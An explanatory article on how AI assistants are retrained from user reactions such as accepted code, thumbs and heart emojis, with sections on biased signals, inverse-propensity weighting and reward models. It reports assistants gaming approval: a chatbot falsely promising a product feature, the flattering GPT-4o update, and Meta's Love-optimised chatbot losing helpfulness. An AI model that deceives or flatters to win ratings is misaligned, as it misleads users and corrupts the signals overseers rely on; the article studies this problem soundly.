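# Learning from after-the-fact ratings of AI suggestions, and how feedback loops distort the signal

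## How a rated suggestion becomes training data

Learning from after-the-fact ratings is a way of improving an AI assistant while people use it. The assistant suggests something a person can take, change or ignore, such as a code edit, a draft or a piece of advice. The company that runs the assistant then trains the next version on the person's reaction. An after-the-fact rating is any judgement that arrives once the person has seen the suggestion. Sometimes the person gives it by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. More often the software infers it from whether the person kept the text, edited it or complained about it.

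Commercial products already work this way. GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train its models on what individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, accept, modify and rate, unless they opt out. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the code editor Cursor releases retrained versions of its suggestion model several times a day. Companies get feedback on an enormous number of real tasks this way, without paying users for their opinions. But they want suggestions that help people, and the feedback records which suggestions people liked.

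### One suggestion, five steps

*Natural language to SQL in low-code platforms* (Aparicio, Arcadinho and colleagues, 2023) describes a complete feedback loop in a product small enough to follow. OutSystems sells a tool for building applications with little hand-written code. Its users often need data from a database but do not know SQL, the language for querying it, so the company added a model that turns plain-language requests into queries.

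1. The assistant shows a suggestion. A developer types something like "Give me the users sorted by country", the model generates a query, and the editor displays it in a simplified visual form.
2. The person reacts. The developer keeps the query, changes it or deletes it. OutSystems chose not to ask for an explicit rating, so this behaviour is all there is.
3. The software records the reaction. It logs which of the three things happened and, after a change, the final state of the query. A separate service stores the request and the layout of the database. Joining the two records gives a request paired with the query the developer ended up with.
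4. The company trains on the record. The team used only the cases in which the developer had edited the query, ran a filter that estimates whether the final query really matches the request, had people label what was left, and retrained the model on the result.
5. The next model's suggestion takes the old one's place. The new version usually goes to half the users first, for comparison with the old, and the winner then serves everyone. The next developer who asks for a list of users gets the new model's query, and the reaction to that query begins another round.

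Aparicio and colleagues call this a virtuous cycle because a better model attracts more use, which yields more feedback. Their later models raised adoption of the feature by 240% and cut its failure rate by 90% compared with the first model they deployed. It is hard to say how much of that improvement came from users' reactions, because production use supplied about 1,000 training pairs, compared with 26,000 from paid crowd workers, and the team also switched to a different model design.

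### The terms

A language model responds to a request by giving every possible suggestion a probability and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers call a model described this way a policy, and write π(y | x) for the probability of suggestion y in situation x. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, which changes how often it makes each suggestion.

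Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned general language and trains it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning instead uses a reward, which is a number expressing how desirable an answer was. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this procedure for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score each response, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A developer's corrected query suits supervised fine-tuning because the model can imitate it. A thumbs-down suits reinforcement learning better because it shows that something was wrong but not what would have been right.

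Reinforcement learning also needs far more scores than users give, and no user has seen the answers that the model writes during training. Developers therefore use past ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rating a new suggestion would get. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) built several such predictors for the AI characters that Meta offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One estimated the chance that a user would answer a message with a thumbs-up emoji, and another the chance that the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. The team still relied mainly on a model of trained annotators' preferences, because they found the signals from users noisy even after extensive filtering.

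Approval is the share of suggestions that people rate favourably after the fact. True quality is how far a suggestion served the person's interests, judged by its actual results, and usually nobody observes it. Approval is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for true quality. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert calls human preference data in general a proxy because no one can write down a precise formula for what people want from a model. A reward model is one step further from true quality because it predicts approval.

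In the strict sense, on-policy data are ratings of suggestions from the same model version that training is about to update. The RLHF Book's *Definitions & Background* notes that people who train language models on preferences also use the term more loosely, for output from the same edition of the model, such as the checkpoint (a saved state of the model) from which preference training starts. Recent ratings matter because a model that has changed makes different suggestions. If last month's version wrote long answers and this month's writes short ones, ratings of the long answers are of limited use.

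### When the person gives the rating

A person can rate a suggestion when they first read it, after using it, or after its consequences are known, and may rate it differently each time.

Someone who rates a suggestion on reading it must rely on the text and an expectation of what will come of it. That is enough when the fault is visible in the text. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a bare yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains, "I said YES or NO only." Waiting to rate that answer would add nothing. Advice about what to buy is harder to judge immediately. In the simulated shop in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot can see the full specifications of three products and the customer cannot. If the customer wants a television with 8K resolution and the chatbot falsely claims that one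 of the three has it, the customer has every reason to be pleased when rating the conversation as it ends. Liang and colleagues call such a judgement foresight. They formally define the value a person reports as an average over the futures that the person believes likely, and the conversation has just influenced those beliefs. An assistant can therefore get a higher rating by giving better advice or by raising the customer's expectations.

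People know more about a suggestion after trying it. The OutSystems developer who keeps a query has presumably looked at what it does. But behaviour alone does not distinguish the four kinds of interaction that Aparicio and colleagues identify: the developer keeps a correct query, corrects a wrong one, changes a correct one because the plan for the application has changed, or leaves a wrong one in place. A log entry of "kept" covers both a success and an unnoticed failure, which is why the team needed its filter.

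Once the consequences of a suggestion are known, the rating can be based on them. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of software agents that learn from feedback after deployment, describes two forms of such feedback. The weaker form is a single yes or no, as when a customer confirms that the problem is solved, a later automatic check passes, or a reviewer signs off. The richer form is a correction, such as an expert review or a resolved support ticket, that supplies the right course of action after a failure. Liang and colleagues call judgement at this stage hindsight, as when the television has arrived and the buyer can see whether it is 8K.

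Later ratings are harder to collect because people move on, and harder to tie to a suggestion because other causes also affect the result. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users of a coding agent mostly respond within an hour of an edit. They expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, since the user will be judging a finished piece of work. However, even a late rating is only as good as the person's knowledge of the outcome, and there are some outcomes the person never learns about.

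### Two meanings of "meta-learning"

People sometimes call the whole arrangement meta-learning, or learning to learn. The term has a loose and a strict sense, and Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020) complain in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* that even specialists use it inconsistently.

The loose sense of "learning to learn" comes from a definition by the computer scientist Sebastian Thrun, which Hospedales and colleagues cite. Under this definition, a system learns to learn if its performance on a family of tasks improves with the number of tasks it has seen. An assistant that gets better at suggesting because it has gathered ratings over many episodes with many users fits well enough. But the definition leaves open how to measure performance, and an assistant can get better at winning approval while becoming less helpful.

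In the strict sense there are two loops, one inside the other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the division simply: the inner loop learns from the examples of one task, and the outer loop works across a set of tasks to adjust how the inner loop learns. Let θ stand for the assistant's parameters and ω for everything that governs how it learns. For each task i, the inner loop finds

θᵢ*(ω) = the θ that minimises the task loss on the training data of task i, given ω

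where a loss is a number that is smaller when the model does better. The outer loop then finds

ω* = the ω that minimises the sum, over all tasks i, of the outer loss of θᵢ*(ω) on held-out data

The inner loop treats ω as fixed. Only the outer loop can change it, and it evaluates each ω by how well the assistant performs after learning with it. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), ω can include the size of each training step, the number of passes over the data or the starting parameters. Hospedales and colleagues add that it can also include the loss that the inner loop minimises.

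Applied to ratings, that last possibility could mean that the inner loop adapts the assistant to one user's reactions, while the outer loop sets how much a thumbs-up counts against an edit, or how far to trust a user who approves of everything. If the outer loop is also optimized for approval, the system merely learns to win approval more efficiently, so the outer loop needs a better measure of quality than ratings. Audited outcomes can provide one. These are a small set of suggestions whose true quality someone has checked independently of the users' ratings.

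Retraining every week on the latest ratings with a fixed procedure is not meta-learning in the strict sense. Hospedales and colleagues make the same point about most continual learning, in which models learn from a stream of tasks, because its methods usually set no explicit objective for how well the system learns.

### An invented example

Suggestions with higher approval can be worse than those with lower approval, even when most ratings are sensible. For example, an assistant might make both careful suggestions, which state its doubts and mention what could go wrong, and confident ones, which offer one clear answer. The figures below are invented.

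| Suggestions made | Approved | Truly helped |
|---|---|---|
| Careful only | 50% | 60% |
| Confident only | 65% | 45% |
| Half of each | 57.5% | 52.5% |

The assistant starts with half its suggestions confident and half careful. If a share c of its suggestions is confident, approval is 50 + 15c per cent and true help is 60 − 15c per cent. Each time ten suggestions in every hundred move from careful to confident, approval rises by 1.5 percentage points and true help falls by the same amount, so someone who sees only the approval column would think the assistant was steadily improving.

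The users in this example could be judging most suggestions correctly. The table gives only totals, not which individual suggestions people approve. Suppose that out of 100 careful suggestions, 60 help, and users approve 50 of those 60 and none of the rest. Suppose too that out of 100 confident suggestions, users approve all 45 that help and another 20 that merely sound right. The rating is then correct for 170 of the 200 suggestions, or 85%, yet the confident kind gets more approvals despite helping less often. This happens because the errors favor confident suggestions, which gain 20 approvals they did not deserve, while careful ones lose 10 they did. If users had instead made random mistakes at the same rate on both kinds, and been right more often than wrong, the careful kind would still have received more approvals, though by a smaller margin.

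### Where the loop can go wrong

Ratings can be missing in a systematic way, because people whom a product serves badly may stop using it. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) describes this pattern for non-native speakers. Ratings can also be wrong. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports a simulated service test in which customers could not see whether the job was done, and 80% of the attempts a small model learned from were failures for which the customer had thanked it. Optimisation can increase approval while making suggestions less helpful. This danger became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users after an update that, among other changes, added thumbs ratings to the reward. Retraining can compound small errors, since each version learns from the rated output of the one before. Suggestions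 can also change the people who rate them, and those people's changed characteristics then enter the next round of training. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this an individual feedback loop.

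## What is recorded after a suggestion, and what goes unrecorded

A developer may accept a suggested block of code, delete half of it a minute later and never click thumbs up or thumbs down. Software can log all of this, but the reactions conflict, so a company has to decide which of them count as approval.

### From thumbs to surveys

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a deliberate judgement of one answer, but a vague one. A thumbs-down on a recipe might mean that the quantities were wrong, that the answer was too long or that the person is vegan. An emoji reaction in a chat is even vaguer, because people also use a thumbs-up just to acknowledge a message.

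Both kinds of rating are voluntary, and voluntary feedback can be very scarce compared with what software logs automatically. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used both logs and written feedback from a large technology company. The log contained 66,239 suggestions that 113 developers had accepted or rejected over six months. The written feedback consisted of 25 records from about six weeks, although the company may have received more than it shared. Those few comments still gave reasons that the log lacked, such as suggestions that arrived too slowly or interrupted too often.

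Accepting a suggestion takes no extra effort, because pressing a key to accept it is part of the work, so every suggestion that appears gets an outcome. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) distinguishes suggestions that a developer accepts, explicitly dismisses, or ignores by doing neither. An ignored suggestion may have been useless, or the developer may have been looking at another part of the screen.

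Copying an answer from a chat assistant is roughly equivalent to accepting a suggestion. According to *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026), people often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from an open-ended conversation, whether or not it satisfied them. Anyone who treats an uncopied answer as a failure will mark many good conversations as bad.

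Retention measures how much accepted text survives. Microsoft counts the characters that a user has accepted and not reverted after 30 seconds, and again after five minutes. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company added such a measure because it had optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. A suggestion that closes a bracket, for example, is easy to accept but saves almost no work.

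Acceptance and retention can also differ for longer suggestions. When retained characters fell with an early version of Microsoft's unified model, the team suspected that developers were accepting promising beginnings and later rewriting them because the rest of the code was missing. Retention is measured only for accepted suggestions, and a count taken after five minutes doesn't reflect bugs that surface the following week.

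Users' follow-up messages to chatbots often contain feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every message after the opening request in about a hundred conversations. They counted praise, corrections, complaints, rephrased requests and requests for missing information as feedback. In WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with GPT models, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback. In LMSYS, which comes from a site where people compare chatbots, 43 of 74 did. Both figures are probably higher than the general rate, because every WildChat conversation in the sample continued past the first answer, and the LMSYS conversations came from a set in which earlier researchers had already found feedback. Most of the feedback was negative, and praise was rare.

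Companies cannot read all these messages by hand, so much of this feedback goes unrecorded. Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to find it. In the fully labelled conversations, the model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

A survey some weeks later can cover what the log misses, such as whether the code caused trouble or the advice turned out well. But the usual weaknesses of late ratings are worse in a survey, because people answer about the assistant as a whole. The company decides how often to run surveys.

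### How the interface moves acceptance

Whether a developer accepts a suggestion depends on when and how the editor displays it, as well as on the developer's judgement of it. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) tested this by changing how long a coding assistant waited before making a suggestion. Nine developers at a research lab used the assistant over two months, under three successive settings.

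| Setting | Suggestions shown | Accepted | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately after every keystroke | 5,460 | 267 | 4.9% |
| After a fixed pause of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds | 1,225 | 189 | 15.4% |
| After a pause that adjusted to the developer | 1,032 | 192 | 18.6% |

The adjustable pause was itself a small feedback loop. Every minute, the software shortened the pause if the developer had been accepting many suggestions and lengthened it otherwise, within limits that depended on whether the developer seemed to be writing code or debugging.

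Al Awad and colleagues designed the study to isolate timing, which implies that the model stayed the same throughout. They identify it only as a Qwen model and do not give its version.

They attribute the improvement largely to suggestions no longer appearing while developers were still typing. Developers had been dismissing some suggestions within 0.3 seconds, too fast to have read them, and these dismissals fell from 8.7% of all rejections to 1.3% and then 0.36%. But this drop can explain only a small part of the improvement, because removing all 453 instant dismissals from the first setting raises its acceptance rate from 4.9% to 5.3%.

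The rest probably comes from a change in when suggestions appear. Without a delay, someone typing a ten-letter name could see up to ten suggestions and accept at most one. With a delay, they might see only one, after finishing the name. The model would also have more text to work from by then, so it could make a better suggestion without having improved at all.

The jump from 4.9% to 15.4% is large enough to outweigh most doubts about the design, even though the settings were tested one after another and the nine participants were volunteers. The further rise to 18.6% is much less certain, because it only just passes a significance test that treats every suggestion as independent, although they all came from the same few people.

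Microsoft has stronger evidence because it ran a randomized experiment on Copilot users. Previously, a suggestion that a developer had ignored could reappear in a different visual form, for example as a proposed edit instead of grey text at the cursor. Microsoft stopped this for half the users in the experiment and gave both halves the same model checkpoint. Dismissals per user fell by 22.4%, but acceptances and retained characters did not change significantly. A team that looked only at dismissals would have thought the model was much better, when the only change was that ignored suggestions no longer reappeared in another form.

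Other display settings also affected acceptance. When Microsoft turned off a feature that shows long suggestions bit by bit as they arrive, users accepted 10.2% fewer suggestions. Removing a 200-millisecond wait before the editor showed suggestions it had already stored had no detectable effect on acceptances, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

### How the user moves acceptance

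Some people accept far more suggestions than others. Jiang and colleagues used their log to build a program that predicts, before a suggestion appears, whether the developer will accept it. The program has twelve inputs, including the share of recent suggestions that the developer accepted, the same share for the project, and the version of the code editor. None of them describes the suggestion itself, yet the program was right 92.2% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions.

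The developer's past acceptance of suggestions was the second most useful input, after the editor's version. Removing past acceptance lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on that test set and by 6.5 points on one with the natural proportion of rejected suggestions, about nine in ten. Jiang and colleagues treat the editor's version as a stand-in for the model's version, which the company would not disclose.

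They interpret the link with past acceptance as a positive feedback loop, in which satisfied developers come to trust the tool and use it more. Some developers may also just be less demanding, or the assistant may be better at certain kinds of work, so that a developer who writes a lot of routine code has good reason to accept more. We can't tell these explanations apart from the log alone. In each case, a comparison of two models can mislead, because average acceptance can rise when enthusiastic users join or sceptical ones leave, even if the suggestions stay the same.

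### The dispute over complaints in conversation

Messages that users write after a bad answer ought to be more informative than a click, because they often explain what went wrong. Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from them.

Liu and colleagues collected answers that users had complained about and asked GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the models in the original conversations, to write two replacements for each. It wrote the first from the user's request alone, and the second from the request, the old answer and the complaint. If the complaint contained useful information, the second replacement should have been better.

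A reward model then compared the two. It preferred the replacement informed by the complaint only 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, and 19% of the time when it was given only the original request.

Liu and colleagues also used the replacements to train two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. As a control, they trained the same models on new answers to randomly chosen requests. GPT-4 then graded the trained models on two sets of questions: MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions with a follow-up each, and a sample of 500 from WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. These are the results with data from WildChat:

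| Trained on new answers to | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random requests | 6.19 | 28.74 | 5.96 | 56.16 |
| Requests that led to a complaint, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 27.97 | 5.77 | 51.66 |
| Requests that led to a complaint, complaint used | 6.86 | 23.38 | 6.32 | 31.80 |

Using the complaint improved scores on the short questions and lowered them on the hard ones, sharply for Mistral. The LMSYS data showed a similar pattern, except that Mistral's score on the short questions barely changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, and that a model trained to guess what users want but haven't said may follow precise instructions less closely.

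They also tried the simplest use of feedback, encouraging answers that drew praise and discouraging those that drew complaints. This lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3 with the LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat, although it helped Mistral in most of the tests. One reason to be wary of praise is that many of the praised answers in LMSYS were replies to people who were trying to get the chatbot to break its safety rules and who encouraged it when it complied.

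In a September 2026 reply, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue that the feedback is useful and that the automated judges failed to detect this. They took good answers to 500 difficult requests and had a model write four faulty versions of each, one for each type of error. The errors were small, such as a reversed condition or a missing safety step. This produced 2,000 answers with known errors. They then asked a model to improve each answer, with or without simulated user feedback, and repeated the comparison on 1,000 real complaints from public collections of conversations.

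Feedback helped in every case. On the real complaints, Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 70% of the time without feedback and 89% of the time with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 26% to 53%. Even a vague complaint helped. In a smaller test on the inserted errors, Qwen3-8B fixed 49% of them without feedback, 60% when told only that the answer was wrong (about as much as a thumbs-down conveys), and 81% when told how to correct it.

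Don-Yehiya and colleagues then kept only the cases where the revision with feedback had fixed the fault and the revision without it had not. They used a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge each pair of revisions, with ties allowed.

| Source of the fault | Model that revised the answer | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted error | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% |
| Inserted error | Qwen3-8B | 80.9% |
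| Real complaint | Gemini 3 Flash | 34% |
| Real complaint | Qwen3-8B | 54% |

The judge did worst on faults that a capable model had been unable to fix alone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues take this to mean that models struggle to recognise improvements they could not make themselves. They also found that revisions made without feedback contained more stylistic changes, which the judge tended to prefer.

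This is a good explanation for the disappointing result that Liu and colleagues got from their reward model, since the two comparisons are so similar. It is less convincing for the training results, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train anything and say only that they expect the finding to carry over. They also relied on an automated judge to decide whether a fault had been fixed, although this one knew what the user had complained about. Human annotators agreed well with the judge on the inserted errors (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but only weakly on the real complaints (0.24).

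Both groups may be right, because they asked different questions. A complaint can help a model fix the answer that prompted it without making the model better at answering other people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter out complaints that reflected one person's wishes, such as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions wanting a vegan one. The filter removed 52% of the real complaints. Liu and colleagues trained on complaints without such a filter, which could account for part of the harm they found.

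### Who rates, and what they get to see

All of these signals systematically leave things out. Selection bias arises when the people who give ratings, or the occasions on which they give them, differ from the rest. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of films. People mostly watch and rate films they like, so the average rating on a film site is higher than it would be if everyone rated everything. Ratings of an assistant can be biased in either direction. Annoyed users may be quicker to click, or they may leave without responding, in which case their follow-up messages are missing too. Al Awad and colleagues invited 25 developers to use their assistant, but only nine used it enough to count, so the acceptance rates come only from people who found the tool worth keeping.

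Exposure bias arises because nobody can rate a suggestion that never appeared. If the assistant nearly always recommends the same software library, it collects thousands of ratings for that library and almost none for the alternatives, one of which might be better. The problem grows when past ratings are used to choose what to show next. Jiang and colleagues propose using their prediction program to hide suggestions that developers would probably reject. On the test set with natural proportions, the program would have hidden about 14% of the suggestions that developers accepted. Once such a filter is running, the log doesn't record these mistakes, and the next version of the filter learns from that log. Missing outcomes can also distort the assistant's behaviour, since training may favour behaviour whose failures nobody records.

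Ratings can mislead simply because some users are more likely to leave them than others. In an invented example, an assistant makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 600 satisfy the user and 400 do not. Satisfied users leave a rating 2% of the time, and dissatisfied users 6% of the time. Satisfied users therefore leave 12 of the 36 ratings, or 33%, even though 60% of the suggestions satisfied the user.

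| | Suggestions | Share rated | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 600 | 2% | 12 thumbs up |
| Dissatisfied | 400 | 6% | 24 thumbs down |

The company sees 36 ratings, of which 12 are positive, and concludes that 33% of its suggestions satisfy people, when the true figure is 60%. Everyone in the example rates honestly, and collecting more ratings would not help, because a million suggestions would produce 36,000 ratings and the same 33%.

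### Inverse-propensity weighting

If the company knew how often each group leaves a rating, it could correct the distortion. A satisfied user has a 2% chance of rating, so each thumbs-up stands for 50 satisfied users, and 12 of them stand for 600. A dissatisfied user has a 6% chance, so each thumbs-down stands for about 17 dissatisfied users, and 24 of them stand for 400. The company would then estimate that 600 of 1,000 users, or 60%, were satisfied.

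Statisticians call the chance of observing a rating its propensity, and the correction is inverse-propensity weighting because it divides by that chance. Let N be the number of suggestions shown, let yᵢ be 1 if suggestion i satisfied the user and 0 if it did not, and let pᵢ be the probability that the user rated it. The estimate is

satisfaction = (1/N) × the sum, over all rated suggestions, of yᵢ / pᵢ

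This is correct on average because suggestion i enters the sum with probability pᵢ and contributes yᵢ / pᵢ when it does, so its expected contribution is yᵢ.

Survey researchers and medical statisticians had long used the method when Schnabel and colleagues applied it to recommender systems. Schnabel's team treated a recommendation like a drug in a medical study, where we see how a person responded to the treatment they received and have to estimate how they would have responded to another.

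They tested it on a complete set of film ratings, revealing only about 5% of them and making low ratings less likely to appear. They then compared two sets of predictions. One wrongly gave five stars to some films that users had rated one star, and the other did the same to an equal number of films rated four stars. The one-star mistakes are worse, with a true average error of 0.102, compared with 0.026 for the four-star mistakes. An ordinary average over the visible ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which reverses the order, because few of the one-star ratings were visible. The weighted estimates matched the true values to three decimal places.

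*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) extended the method to clicks on search results. People click on results near the top partly because they look there. In the simplest version of the model, someone clicks on a result if they look at it and find it relevant, and the chance of looking depends only on its position. If people look at the fifth result 20% of the time, a click there counts five times as much as a click on a result that everyone sees. The calculation uses only the clicks, so nobody has to guess whether an unclicked result was bad or just unseen. To estimate the chance of looking at each position, Joachims and colleagues ran a small experiment that randomly moved results to the top. They report that the method substantially improved a working search engine.

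The same approach can help with an assistant under certain conditions, the most demanding of which is that the company knows the propensities. For exposure bias it often can, because it controls what the assistant shows and can record the probability of each suggestion. For selection bias, users decide whether to rate, and the company can't work out their propensities from the ratings alone. In the example above, the company would expect 12 thumbs up and 24 thumbs down from 1,000 suggestions if 600 users were satisfied and rated at 2%, while the 400 dissatisfied users rated at 6%. It would expect the same counts if 333 users were satisfied and everyone rated at 3.6%. Guessing does not help much either. A company that believed satisfied users rated 3% of the time instead of 2% would count 400 satisfied and 400 dissatisfied users, and estimate that 50% were satisfied.

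According to Joachims and colleagues, propensities can be estimated only if they depend solely on things one can observe. The position of a search result is observable, unlike the satisfaction of a user who never clicks. The company would need information from outside the log, which it could get, for instance, by choosing suggestions at random and getting nearly all of the users who received them to say what they thought.

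The method also fails when a propensity is zero. If the assistant never makes a suggestion, or if some users never rate anything, there is no rating to give extra weight to. Schnabel and colleagues therefore assume that every rating had some chance of being visible. An assistant can meet this condition by occasionally showing suggestions it would not normally choose, though some of these will be worse.

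Very small propensities cause a milder form of the same problem, because the estimate then depends on a handful of ratings. The 12 thumbs up in the example could easily have been 9 or 15 by chance, which would have made the estimate 45% or 75%. Schnabel and colleagues describe a variant, usually more stable, that divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. In the example, that sum is the estimated number of all users, satisfied or not. With 24 thumbs down in each case, the variant gives 53% and 65%. It introduces a slight bias, which was negligible in their test.

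Even with perfect weights, the result estimates only what all users would have said. If customers politely thank an assistant for a job it did not do, weighting makes the count of thanks more accurate but does not reveal that the job was left undone.

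## From ratings to changes in the model

Once a company decides which reactions count as approval, it can train the model to imitate approved suggestions or train it directly on yes/no labels. It can also build a reward model and optimise against it, or reward and penalise the model's latest suggestions as users react to them.

### Imitating approved suggestions

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on approved suggestions. The company discards everything that users rejected or ignored and trains the model to reproduce the rest. For each remaining suggestion y in situation x, the loss is

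loss = −log π(y | x)

The loss is zero if the model is certain to make the suggestion, and it grows as the suggestion becomes less probable. Training therefore moves probability towards approved suggestions. All other suggestions become slightly less probable, because probabilities must add up to one, but rejected suggestions lose no more probability than those nobody saw.

Kongsilp tested this kind of training on a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, that attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night the model trained on the attempts that had really succeeded, along with recent successes from earlier nights. Its exam score, which measures how well its purchases match requests it never practised on, rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week. Almost all of the gain came from completing more purchases. The model bought something in 19% of exam tasks before training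 and in 99% after two weeks. The products it bought matched the requests about as well as before (63 out of 100, down from 67), although it was now also completing tasks it used to abandon, which were presumably harder.

The method needs enough approved suggestions to imitate. In another of Kongsilp's tests, the model learned only from what a simulated user explicitly praised, and the user praised only perfect purchases. This produced between zero and seven lessons in two weeks. Three of the five runs ended with scores of 54 to 61, while the other two stayed at 14 to 19, close to where they had started.

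GitHub found imitation too limited for a different reason. Copilot's "next edit suggestions" predict the change a developer is about to make, and the first successful version learned from editing sessions that GitHub's own volunteers recorded. GitHub explains that this training can show a model good edits but cannot explicitly teach it what makes an edit bad. It also cannot use the much larger amount of code that has no recorded correct next edit. The team therefore added reinforcement learning, with a large language model grading each suggestion against written criteria that the team kept revising. Training no longer required a user's reaction to every suggestion, but the model was then learning the grader's judgments.

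### Predicting ratings with a reward model

A reward model is another way to score suggestions that no user has seen. Developers usually train one on pairs of answers to the same request, where someone has marked one as better. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y, the standard assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that

probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

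where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Users of a product normally see one answer at a time, so a company with thumbs or emoji reactions trains the reward model to predict the chance of a favourable reaction instead.

The company then trains the assistant to write answers with high scores, while penalising it for moving too far from the model it started as, π_ref. The assistant maximises

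average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the new probabilities differ from the old ones, and β sets how heavily a difference is penalized. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact solution to this problem, a policy that multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose two answers were equally likely and the reward model scores one a point higher. That answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and 148 times as likely with β = 0.2. A reward model that mistakenly prefers a certain style by one point can therefore change the assistant a lot.

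### Meta's Love reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes applying this method at Meta to the Love reaction, a heart emoji that users can attach to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. All the figures come from Meta's own staff.

The team wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to lasting satisfaction. To test that link, they checked whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. If the share of a user's first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. These figures adjust for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but they don't show that answers that earn hearts make people stay. People who enjoy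 chatting with a machine may both stay longer and give more hearts.

Users give a heart, or Love reaction, to only about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues assembled a million examples, increased the share with hearts to a tenth, and trained a reward model called P[Love] to tell messages with hearts from those without. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, including those that users had liked but not reacted to. Given one message with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with a heart higher 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions that Meta measured among real users.

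P[Love] was much worse at judging the content of an answer. Han and colleagues found that it could barely distinguish factual answers from false ones, and that it sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request, because people rarely give refusals a heart. They concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone.

They therefore combined it with two other reward models, which had learned from trained annotators' judgements of helpfulness and safety. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four answers and was trained to imitate the one a reward model rated best. The team made three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to P[Love], and randomly assigned each user to one. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

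| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness / safety / Love | 0.7 / 0.3 / 0 | 0.7 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.7 / 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Love reactions compared with baseline | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. Han and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval equivalent to an increase of 19% to 37%. For the moderate version, the interval runs from 0.7% to 19%. Both intervals are too narrow because the calculation treats messages as independent, although one person may send many. The 28% increase is probably real, but the moderate version's smaller increase could be due to chance.

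Han and colleagues' own results don't support their statement, early in the paper, that helpfulness and safety were maintained alongside the 28% increase. They report that the aggressive version's helpfulness score fell by 16%, though a percentage means little for a score without a natural zero. If the score follows the Bradley-Terry scale, a fall of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. Helpfulness fell further as the weight on Love increased in training, even though Helpfulness and Love scores generally rose and fell together.

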